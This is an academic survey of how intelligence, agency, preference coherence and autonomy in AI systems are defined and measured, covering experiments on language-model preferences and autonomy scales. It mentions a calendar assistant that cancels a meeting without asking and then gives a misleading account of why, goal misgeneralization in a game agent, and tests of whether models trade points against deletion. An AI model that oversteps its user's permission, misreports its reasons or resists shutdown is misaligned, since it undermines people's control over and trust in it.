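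In an example with only two environments, the simple one takes 2 bits to describe and has a weight of 2<sup>−2</sup> = 0.25. The complicated one takes 5 bits and has a weight of 2<sup>−5</sup> ≈ 0.031. A specialist has an expected reward of 0.9 in the simple environment and 0 in the complicated one, and a generalist has an expected reward of 0.6 in both.

| | Simple (weight 0.25) | Complicated (weight 0.031) | Υ |
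|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.9 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.169 |

The specialist scores higher, which is a problem for a measure of general ability. Generalists do better on the full measure because it includes infinitely many environments, but the simplest ones still have the most influence. An environment's simplicity also depends on the programming language used to describe it. If another language described the first environment in 5 bits and the second in 2, the specialist's score would fall to 0.028, while the generalist's would stay at 0.169.

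Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The objection seems fair. Simplicity may be a good guide to which environment an agent is in, but an agent isn't less intelligent because it has to cope with environments that take longer to describe, such as hospitals and tax law.

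Nobody can compute the universal intelligence measure exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every object. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that it is computable only in the limit, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. They approximated it by testing agents on a random sample of programs.

In "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, instead defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. A system is more intelligent if it needs less experience and less built-in knowledge to become good at tasks it wasn't prepared for. Suppose two programs both win 80% of their games at a new card game. One learned from 50 games, while the programmers of the other spent a year writing the strategy into it. Universal intelligence could give them similar scores,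 or favour the second because it wins from the first hand. It penalises slow learning, since reward lost along the way counts, but it doesn't penalise built-in knowledge. Chollet would credit the second program's skill mostly to its programmers, rather as Block did with his conversation machine. To test for this efficiency, Chollet designed puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

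Neither definition specifies what an agent is. A device that does nothing still implements a rule for selecting actions, so the Legg–Hutter formula gives it a score, and it does well in an environment that rewards keeping still. Whether something could be intelligent without being an agent is a separate question.

### The utility function of a rock

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that expected utility maximisation can trivially describe any behaviour if the utility function applies to whole histories of what a system does. Maximising expected utility in this sense therefore doesn't distinguish agents from other things.

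For any system, we can construct a utility function that it maximises perfectly. The function assigns 1 to a history if the system behaves throughout it as it actually would in each situation, and 0 otherwise. The system then always achieves a utility of 1, which is the highest possible. A rock, for example, perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to histories in which it lies still until something pushes it. By the same method, Eva's swaps can count as rational. If she values the experience of swapping tickets, she got something she wanted for the £30 she spent going from Rome to Lima to Kyoto and back to Rome.

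The obvious fix is to restrict what the utility function can depend on. If Eva's utilities may depend only on where she goes and how much money she has left, her behaviour is inconsistent. But we have to choose the restriction, and we do so by considering what a person could plausibly care about. That is reasonable for Eva, whom we already regard as an agent. It helps much less with an unfamiliar machine, because what the machine could care about is part of what we want to find out. Another reply, from Dennett, is that a utility function counts only if it gives useful predictions, and the rock's does not.

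A more basic reason the theorem can't pick out agents is that it starts from preferences between options, and a rock has no options. Von Neumann and Morgenstern tell us when an agent's preferences are consistent, but they assume the agent exists.

### Will advanced systems become coherent?

Some AI researchers nevertheless think the theory predicts how future AI systems will behave. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced systems would come to maximise expected utility, because otherwise they would accept trades that are certain to leave them worse off. Such arguments are called coherence arguments. The philosopher Adam Bales concluded in 2023 that this reasoning fails. Harris's *Summary* of Bales's paper breaks the reasoning into three claims: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict the behaviour of agents that maximise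 expected utility.

Much of the dispute concerns the second claim, and especially completeness. Suppose Tom can't rank a holiday in Rome against one in Kyoto, and adding free breakfast in Rome doesn't settle the matter, although he would rather have Rome with breakfast than without. He isn't indifferent between the two cities, because then the breakfast would make him choose Rome. If Tom starts with Rome and breakfast, he might swap it for Kyoto, since he doesn't prefer what he has. He might then swap Kyoto for Rome without breakfast for the same reason, and end up with a holiday he likes less than the one he started with.

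But Tom doesn't have to make the second swap. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about exploitation. Money-pump arguments are, but unlike theorems they need substantive assumptions, and he thinks the assumption behind the pump for completeness is probably false. If Tom never accepts anything worse than an option he has already turned down, he keeps the Kyoto ticket and loses nothing. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that in 2023 Petersen worked out a formal rule of this kind that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. The objection also threatens the rest of Gustafsson's argument, which uses completeness to derive transitivity, continuity and independence.

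Defenders of coherence arguments reply that the gap in Tom's preferences may not show in his behaviour. Once he has swapped Rome for Kyoto and refused to swap back, he behaves just like someone who ranks them in some definite way. If we only want to predict behaviour, they say, his memory and his policy together amount to a complete set of preferences. This reply has some force but falls short, because before the first offer there is no ranking from which anyone could predict what Tom will do.

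The first claim is also doubtful, because a system needs to avoid only the exploitation it is likely to meet. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* credits Bales with the point that behaving like an expected utility maximiser can have significant drawbacks and bring only limited benefits. A mail sorter that nobody will ever offer a series of trades has no reason to use computing time to make its preferences consistent. *Absolutist AI* (2023) adds a case in which developers train a system to obey certain rules whatever the consequences, with a reward that reflects whether it obeys. Coherence arguments assume that reward depends only on how good the outcomes are. If breaking a rule lowers the system's reward, training does not push it to drop the rule, even when keeping it leads to worse outcomes.

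Even if the first two claims were true, we would learn little about what advanced systems will want. As *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out, a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and goals. An AI devoted to curing malaria and one devoted to spreading it could be equally coherent, and so could the rock in the construction above. To predict that advanced systems will pursue large-scale goals in the world, we must also assume that their utilities concern the state of the world rather than, say, following the instructions in a conversation. That may well be true of some systems, but no coherence argument establishes it.

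### Do language models have a consistent ranking?

Since 2025, researchers have tested models directly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times in both orders, combined the answers, and fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

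*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] )

where Φ converts a distance into a probability using the normal curve. If *x* is one unit better on average and the two variances add up to 1, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

This fitted the choices better as models became larger. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle like Eva's. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%. The utility of a gamble also came closer to the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, as expected utility theory requires. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, the largest models named their own highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in language models and that some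 were unpleasant. They calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested that last finding by changing the form of the answer. On a four-point scale with no middle option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. When a five-point scale included "no preference", it chose that answer for every pair of countries. Perhaps training had taught the model to give a tactful answer whenever one was available, and the forced choices revealed a real preference. But a ranking that disappears when the model may decline to rank is weak evidence that it values lives unequally. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), forcing a fully rational agent to choose between options it can't compare can make it look only boundedly rational. For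 example, if Tom can't compare Rome and Kyoto, he may seem confused when made to choose between them twenty times.

Combining answers can also make a model's choices look more consistent than they are. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, such as physical cruelty or disloyalty. They used six sets of scenarios, each in two presentation orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. The choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of these sets, but the model followed that ranking at least nine times out of ten in only 8. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Yet when the researchers averaged each model's answers, four of the five models appeared to have clear and nearly identical moral rankings, with physical harm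 worst and disloyalty least bad. The researchers single out three of these models, whose averaged rankings matched none of their individual sets. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over presentation order, so some of the coherence they found may also come from averaging. However, Wasson and colleagues took each answer from the model's first word, without letting it reason beforehand, which probably made the models look less consistent than they would be in normal use.

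One possible explanation is that a model has several rankings and draws on a different one each time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this with seven models. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, a single ranking with random noise implies that it picks A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule too often for chance to explain, even with the wording and the order held fixed. In a dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, one model chose to hit the male athlete over the male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman over the athlete. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better than one ranking did.

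Chawla and colleagues suggest that models contain a "parliament of thoughts", absorbed from millions of writers with different values. Their own control tasks make this less convincing. When they asked models which of two American cities has more people, it took the equivalent of almost five rankings to account for one model's answers. Differences in values don't explain inconsistent answers about population, so at least some of the apparent plurality must come from ignorance or from quirks in how models compare things.

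Models do better when the choices involve money. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama on choices between gambles and found few violations of transitivity, all in versions with further training for chat or instructions. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments with different average returns and risks. On a scale where 1 means no cycles, the models scored between 0.857 and 1. But adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the original two changed how strongly most models favoured one of those two, which shouldn't happen if each option has a fixed utility. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found that models complied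 more consistently when they could reason before answering.

### From choosing to doing

All these experiments record hypothetical choices. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models do the tasks they chose. A model might choose between sorting 40 words and sorting 80, or between two questions from Quora. Models were more likely to choose the shorter version when the task was tedious, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions if the asker wouldn't like the honest answer.

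More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between Quora questions (a correlation of −0.67). Part of this correlation reflects weaker models' habit of picking an option because it comes first or second. Without the models that had this habit badly, the correlation was −0.60 for Quora questions, and for choices between professional tasks it fell to −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer to keep those models in, since choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever the cause. That is fair for measuring how coherent models are, but less so for testing whether capability makes their goals more consistent.

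Another test is whether a model's preferences fit its beliefs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked four models for the probability that a patient had a disease, and separately asked them to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. Suppose a model acts as if missing the disease were five times as bad as a false alarm, and gives the disease a 30% probability. Diagnosing it has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and ruling it out has an expected loss of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so the model should diagnose it. The researchers estimated the losses that best explained each model's decisions. These losses, combined with the model's stated probabilities, accounted for 61% to 82% of its decisions. The losses that the models reported accounted for only 24% to 60%. The estimated losses had an advantage because the researchers chose them to fit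 the behaviour. Still, a model's description of its own priorities seems to be a poor guide to what it does, which is a reason to distrust the calendar assistant's fluent account of why it cancelled the meeting.

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) looked for trade-offs that involve the model itself. Eight models played a game in which they picked 1, 2 or 3 and scored that many points. In five scenarios, picking 3 would also bring a penalty, such as deletion or reduced computing power, at a severity from 0 to 10. In the sixth, picking 2 earned free time. An agent that minded being deleted should give up the extra point once the threat was serious enough. Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario showed a coherent trade-off, and 26 showed none. But the prompt also gave the models the goal of maximising points, so a model that always picked 3 may simply have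 been following instructions.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) is the most direct test of whether these preferences motivate anything. Zhou and Ackerman first fitted utility functions to seven models, and these functions predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model for essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and said that if its work won a competition, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models could do better work, since what they wrote after simply being told to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons.

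Davidson held that a desire is one of the causes of action. A ranking that predicts which button a model presses, but not how well the model works, therefore looks like a poor candidate for a set of desires. But a conscientious translator might also do equally good work for a charity she loves and one she finds dull. And the models did do worse work when success would fund something harmful, winning only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no sponsor. This may be a learned reaction to certain words, since developers probably train models to avoid helping with harmful projects, or it may show that some outcomes do matter to what a model does.

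## Autonomy as independence and autonomy as self-government, from 1978

A system with perfectly consistent preferences may still need someone's permission before it does anything. In that case it lacks independence, which is the sense of autonomy used in engineering.

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a well-known scale of independence in 1978. As *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) notes, they were working on undersea teleoperation, which means controlling underwater vehicles from a distance. Signals travel slowly through water, so the operator can't easily steer every movement and has to leave some decisions to a computer.

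Their scale has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer suggests all the options at level 2, a few at level 3, and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless she objects within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then tells her. At level 8 it tells her only if she asks, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it does everything and ignores her. The assistant that deleted the supplier meeting would be at level 5 if it had asked first, at level 6 if it had given the user ten minutes to object, and at level 7 if it had told her afterwards.

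A scale like this measures how a person and a machine divide the decisions in a task, not how good the machine's decisions are. A program that sells a man's shares whenever a simulated coin lands heads, and never tells him, is at level 10. A single number also describes some systems poorly. A smoke alarm, for example, detects fires on its own but leaves people to put them out. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore proposed in 2000 to give separate ratings for how much a machine automates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

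### A scale for AI agents

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the role that remains for the user. They keep the model, tools and request the same across the levels. The request is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | What the user does in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and decides what to read; the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports when she asks |
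| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the agent's plan, keeps the data analysis for herself, and can take over the agent's share at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Comments on the plan and the findings; she can pause the agent and request changes but can't take over |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies a password when the agent needs one and confirms the format of the report |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log; her only control is an emergency off-switch |

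Since nothing about the model changes from row to row, Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. For example, a developer could require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step, or let an agent that can use only a calculator run unsupervised in the background all day.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That can only be true if "fully autonomous" means more than level 5. A developer could already build a level 5 agent by removing the user's means of replying to an existing agent, though the result might not work well.

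Feng and colleagues also propose a test of which level an agent is at. An evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks without any help, and it counts as level 5 if its success rate reaches some threshold. If it falls short, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent reaches the threshold. But this partly measures skill. An agent that never asks for anything and fails most of its tasks would be rated below level 5, although its developers designed it to operate without a user, which is what Feng and colleagues mean by autonomy.

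### Being able and being free

This test treats as one two properties that Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues had already distinguished in "The Seven Deadly Myths of 'Autonomous Systems'" (2013). Self-sufficiency is a system's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control.

A robot vacuum cleaner that can clean a whole flat, empty itself and recharge is self-sufficient. If its owner has to press a button before it enters each room, it has little self-directedness and wastes her time. A cheaper model might go wherever its program takes it until it gets stuck under the sofa. It has more self-directedness than it can handle, so she has to keep freeing it.

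Self-directedness in Bradshaw's sense requires only that nobody else controls the agent, which is less than moral philosophers mean by autonomy. The cheap vacuum cleaner meets that condition without governing itself in any interesting way.

### Giving oneself the law

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant calls a will autonomous if it is a law to itself. Suppose a man tells the truth because he wants to keep his good name. He gets his rule from that desire, and he would drop the rule if lying became safe. Kant calls this heteronomy, or rule by something else, even though the desire is the man's own. If he tells the truth because he couldn't consistently will that everybody lie when it suits them, his own reason supplies the rule, and he is autonomous.

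Frankfurt, who explained action as guided movement, requires less for self-government. His "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) describes two men addicted to the same drug. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to stay clean. When he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire he doesn't want to act on. The other man, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no preference about which of his desires he acts on. On this approach, people govern themselves if they act on desires that they endorse.

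Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about one's desires is just one more desire, so it is unclear why it should count as what the person as a whole wants. Frankfurt eventually answered that a person can be satisfied with a desire, meaning she has no wish to change her attitude to it, and that she then needs no further endorsement. Whether or not this answer works, endorsement clearly involves something the vacuum cleaner lacks.

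An automatic weather station in Antarctica may run for years without a visit. It is highly independent, but it has no principles and no attitude towards its own aims, so neither Kant nor Frankfurt would call it self-governing. A woman who is paralysed from the neck down can't eat, dress or answer the phone without an assistant. She would score very low on any measure that counts how often other people have to step in. But if she decides to leave her care home, hires her own staff, and sacks one of them for overruling her about when she goes to bed, she governs her own life as much as anyone does.

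### Whose goals are they?

The most common argument against the autonomy of AI systems is that their goals come from people. Popa (2021), in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, gives the example of a program that monitors a patient's mental health. It learns to recognise warning signs that nobody listed for it, and it may then try to get the patient to seek help. But this serves the further goal of improving his well-being, which the designers chose. Popa thinks that any goals an AI system sets for itself are sub-goals of the ones people gave it. Animals are different because nobody gave them the goals of surviving and reproducing.

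*GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that fits her account well. It starts choosing its own work once its user has been away for more than thirty minutes, and nobody gave it a task during one overnight session. However, it chose from built-in routines for inspection and self-improvement, and a preset policy barred it from making payments or publishing anything.

Popa still allows such systems a minimal kind of agency, in which they behave as if they were following a goal. Cossette-Lefebvre is stricter and denies that AI agents pursue ends of their own. According to Facal, Cossette-Lefebvre grants that they interact with and adapt to their surroundings but says they lack "self-directedness", which for him requires more than Bradshaw's freedom from outside control. At the same symposium, Marion Korosec-Serfaty of the Université du Québec à Montréal traced the contrast back to Aristotle,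 for whom natural things have a source of purpose within them, while artefacts get theirs from outside.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2026) argue in *AI and the relationship between agency, autonomy, and moral patiency* that current AI systems operate within rigid, pre-programmed objectives, can't authentically shape their engagement with the world, and lack critical self-reflection and the other skills that full autonomy requires. Only the point about objectives depends on who chose the goals. A system that could examine its goals and give some up would no longer lack self-reflection, even if its designers had written every goal.

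### Parents, hypnotists and coins

One reply is Sebo's point that people also get their desires from biology and upbringing. Popa argues that biology is different because natural selection only looks like a designer, whereas AI systems have actual designers with purposes. But this doesn't help with upbringing. Suppose two surgeons want their daughter to become a surgeon, and choose her toys, school and holiday jobs to that end. Their purpose explains her ambition about as well as a research programme explains a robot's goal. Yet if she is still operating happily at forty, few people would conclude that she is pursuing her parents' ends and not her own. The ambition is presumably hers because she has thought about it, could have given it up, and hasn't.

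Frankfurt held that it doesn't matter how someone came to have the desires she endorses. John Christman, Alfred Mele and others think it does, partly because of cases like hypnosis. If a hypnotist makes a woman want to hand over her savings and wholeheartedly approve of that desire, the desire doesn't seem to be her own. A natural explanation is that the hypnotist bypassed her ability to evaluate what she wants. The designers of an AI system are hard to accuse of this, because the system had no such ability to bypass before they built it, just as a newborn baby has none. They would be more open to criticism if they deliberately built a system that could never question its goals.

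Another reply is that learning can produce goals that nobody specified. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. Reaching the end can't have been a useful sub-goal of collecting the coin, since the agent ran there even when that meant missing the coin.

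Popa treats surprising behaviour of this kind as a failure by the standards of the design. She discusses a Mars rover that learns new ways to explore and falls into a hole, and a toy robot that learns to run around a flat and injures a child. Both count as failures because they conflict with the designers' goals or with wider norms such as safety. This is a sensible way to decide what the engineers should fix, but it doesn't show that the agent in the video game was trying to get the coin.

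However, a goal isn't the agent's own just because nobody else chose it. The game-playing agent has no attitude towards running to the right. In this respect it is more like Frankfurt's wanton than the surgeon, and the reply from learning doesn't show that it governs itself.

The objection that designers chose a system's goals doesn't count against its independence. The weather station runs by itself even though people chose its purpose. The objection also doesn't count against self-sufficiency or Bradshaw's self-directedness, which depend on what a system can do and who controls it now. It does bear on self-government, but mostly because systems with goals chosen by designers usually can't question them. For Kant, a goal from the system's own appetites would be no better than one from a programmer. He would ask whether the system can test its principles by reason, and Frankfurt would ask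 whether it endorses what moves it. A system that can do neither would lack self-government even if its goals had been generated at random. Theorists who tie a system's own ends to self-maintenance can instead base the objection on the fact that most machines do nothing to produce themselves.

### When nobody can overrule the agent

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, proposes a definition of autonomy that ignores where goals come from. It uses the idea of a mandate, which is a record of what an agent may do on someone's behalf and which that person can revoke. If *J*ₜ is the mandate at time *t*, an agent is autonomous when

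*J*ₜ = ∅

which means that nobody holds a mandate over it. Otherwise it is a delegated agent. A driverless car is delegated, however well it drives, if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. An agent that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous. Someone may own an autonomous agent and be able to shut it down, because Ferreira distinguishes the power to stop an agent from the authority to direct it.

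The laboratory agent in *HERA* (2026), which measures quantum devices, has considerable independence under this kind of retained authority. In one mode, it runs its own measurements once the operator grants it autonomy with an agreed phrase. It never changes a safety limit itself, and after stopping it can resume only if the operator grants autonomy again. It is delegated by Ferreira's definition, even while it works alone.

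This definition picks out something important, because an agent that nobody has the authority to overrule may be hard to correct, whatever its abilities. But it is closer to an older use of the word than to independence or self-government. The Greeks called a city autonomous if it lived under its own laws and not another power's. Under this definition, a nurse whose hospital can overrule her is a delegated agent at work, even if she has thought harder about her principles than someone who answers to nobody.

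The definition also has odd results. Suppose the user revokes the calendar assistant's mandate but, because of a bug, the program keeps rearranging her diary. If it was already an agent, it has now become autonomous, although its goals and code haven't changed. Directing an agent is also hard to distinguish from stopping it in practice, because an owner who can switch an agent off whenever he dislikes its goals, and start a copy with different ones, has nearly as much control over those goals as someone who can edit them.

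### How long agents run by themselves

Since 2025, developers have had enough agents in use to measure their independence directly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and recorded how long it worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic acknowledges that this is only a rough measure of autonomy, since a faster model finishes the same work sooner.

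Users also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approving each step about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. This is probably because they stopped approving every action and started watching for problems instead, which is roughly a move from level 5 to level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

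Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. In Bradshaw's terms, their self-sufficiency exceeded their self-directedness. One piece of evidence is that the longest stretches grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model. Another is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That comparison is weakened by the fact that METR's figure is the time a person would need, and the model might finish the same task much sooner.

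Independence has since increased, at least in AI research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports internal OpenAI figures for tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours. Agents completed 23% of these without human intervention in March 2026 and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The researchers also changed which tasks they handed over, so part of the improvement may come from better delegation. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over a six-month period still needed at least one human intervention.

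These averages are a poor guide to any particular job. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). A researcher could reasonably leave an agent unsupervised for the first kind of work but not for the second.

Other researchers have looked at what prompts an agent to take its next step. *TraceLab* (2026) found that coding agents took about eight steps and made eleven tool calls for each user request, and that tool results triggered most of the steps. *TraceDance* (2026) found that people wrote 74.8% of the inputs in Claude Code sessions but only 30.8% in sessions with another agent, OpenClaw. The surrounding software generated the rest, including reminders and scheduled "heartbeats" that wake the agent at set times. A heartbeat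 lets an agent start work while its user is asleep, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to do that work.

All these measurements concern independence, which fits Anthropic's definition of autonomy as operating independently of human direction and oversight. On such a measure, an agent can score lower because it governs itself. A woman who stops halfway through a job to ask herself whether it is still worth doing works for a shorter stretch, but she is questioning her own aims, which Frankfurt thought a wanton never does. Claude Code also stops partway through its work, and it asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It is usually asking what the user wants, not whether it should want something else itself. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, is to offer the user a choice between approaches.

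## The view that only self-maintaining systems are agents, from 1980

Kant and Frankfurt both tied self-government to a kind of reflection, which excludes bacteria as well as weather stations. Other theorists think a system can have aims of its own without reflecting on them, as long as it keeps itself in existence. A bacterium doesn't reflect on whether to pursue sugar, but it falls apart without food. On this view, finding food is therefore the bacterium's own aim and not one that somebody gave it.

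### Machines that make themselves

The idea comes from *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980) by the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. Part of the book first appeared in Spanish in 1972. Autopoiesis means self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces components, which continually regenerate the network and separate it from its surroundings. In a cell, for example, enzymes help make the membrane's molecules. The membrane keeps the enzymes and their raw materials close enough together for the reactions to continue, so if either the enzymes or the membrane fails for long, the cell loses both.

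A car isn't autopoietic, because factories made its pistons and driving it doesn't produce new ones. A crystal isn't either, because a fixed arrangement of parts defines it. A thermostat keeps a room's temperature roughly constant, whereas an autopoietic system keeps its own organisation constant while matter passes through it.

Maturana and Varela held that a physical system is alive if and only if it is autopoietic, whatever its components are made of. Their theory therefore allows for artificial living things, although it doesn't count cars as alive. They called it "nonsense" to fear that life would stop inspiring awe if people could design it.

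Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela argued that purpose belongs to an observer's description, whether of a bacterium or a torpedo, and that self-production does not give living things purposes. Later theorists kept the idea of autopoiesis, or self-production, but rejected this claim about purpose. Andreas Weber and Varela argued in 2002 that organisms have purposes of their own because they produce themselves. In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo added a requirement of adaptivity. A merely autopoietic system might carry on unchanged until conditions killed it, but an adaptive one responds when it is heading towards such conditions.

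This school is known as enactivism, or sometimes "autopoietic enactivism". Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) think the second label could be misleading because the school's main ideas extend the original theory of autopoiesis and perhaps depart from it. In *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, Bich and Arnellos agree with earlier critics that the original theory was too abstract and did not explain enough about how living things adapt or why they are unstable.

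### Three conditions

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turned these ideas into a definition of agency. They derived three conditions from the idea, common to existing definitions, that an agent does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in an environment.

The first is individuality, which means the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone groups them. If agents depended on observers in this way, every observer would need another observer to make it an agent, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for a network in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest.

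Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be the active source of its interaction with its environment. Knowing which side supplies the energy is not enough to identify the source, since a gliding bird directs its flight but gets most of its energy from the wind. Statistics about which side influences the other are not enough either, because a woman who dives off a cliff and a woman who falls off it interact with the air in nearly the same way all the way down.

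The diver differs because she changed the terms of the interaction when she jumped. Barandiaran and colleagues write this as

*dS*/*dt* = *F*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*)

*dE*/*dt* = *G*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*<sub>*T*</sub>(*S*), with *p* in *Q*

*S* is the state of the agent and *E* the state of the environment. In the first two equations, the change in each depends on both, so neither has a special role. *Q* is the set of conditions on their interaction, such as whether there is rock under the diver's feet, and *p* stands for some of those conditions. In the third equation, the agent's state changes *p* during a limited time *T*, in this case the moment of the jump. There is no corresponding equation for the environment. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller can often choose what to treat as a condition and what as an ordinary variable, a problem that matters more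 for later formal tests of agency.

The last condition, normativity, is that the interaction can succeed or fail by a norm that the system itself generates. A planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they don't succeed or fail at anything. The 2009 paper applies all three conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Serves its own norms? | Agent? |
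|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each of these judgments applies to a single interaction, so the woman whose hand shakes isn't an agent with respect to the shaking, but she is one when she makes a cup of tea.

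### The bacterium and the sugar

The bacterium *E. coli* swims by rotating long, thin filaments called flagella. When they turn one way, it travels fairly straight, and when they turn the other way, it tumbles and ends up facing a random direction. It tumbles less often when the sugar around it has been increasing, so its runs towards the sugar last longer than its runs away, and over time it moves up the gradient. It needs no map to do this, and as Barandiaran and colleagues point out, it detects only the rise and fall of the sugar concentration.

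A bacterium meets the individuality condition because its metabolism makes the membrane and the enzymes that keep the metabolism going. This metabolism determines what is good or bad for the bacterium. Sugar supplies its reactions and a poison that damages the membrane stops them, regardless of what a biologist prefers, so the bacterium has norms of its own. It also meets the asymmetry condition because, unlike a speck of dust drifting through the same water, it can change how much sugar it encounters by changing how often it tumbles. The sugar it absorbs then helps to rebuild the bacterium.

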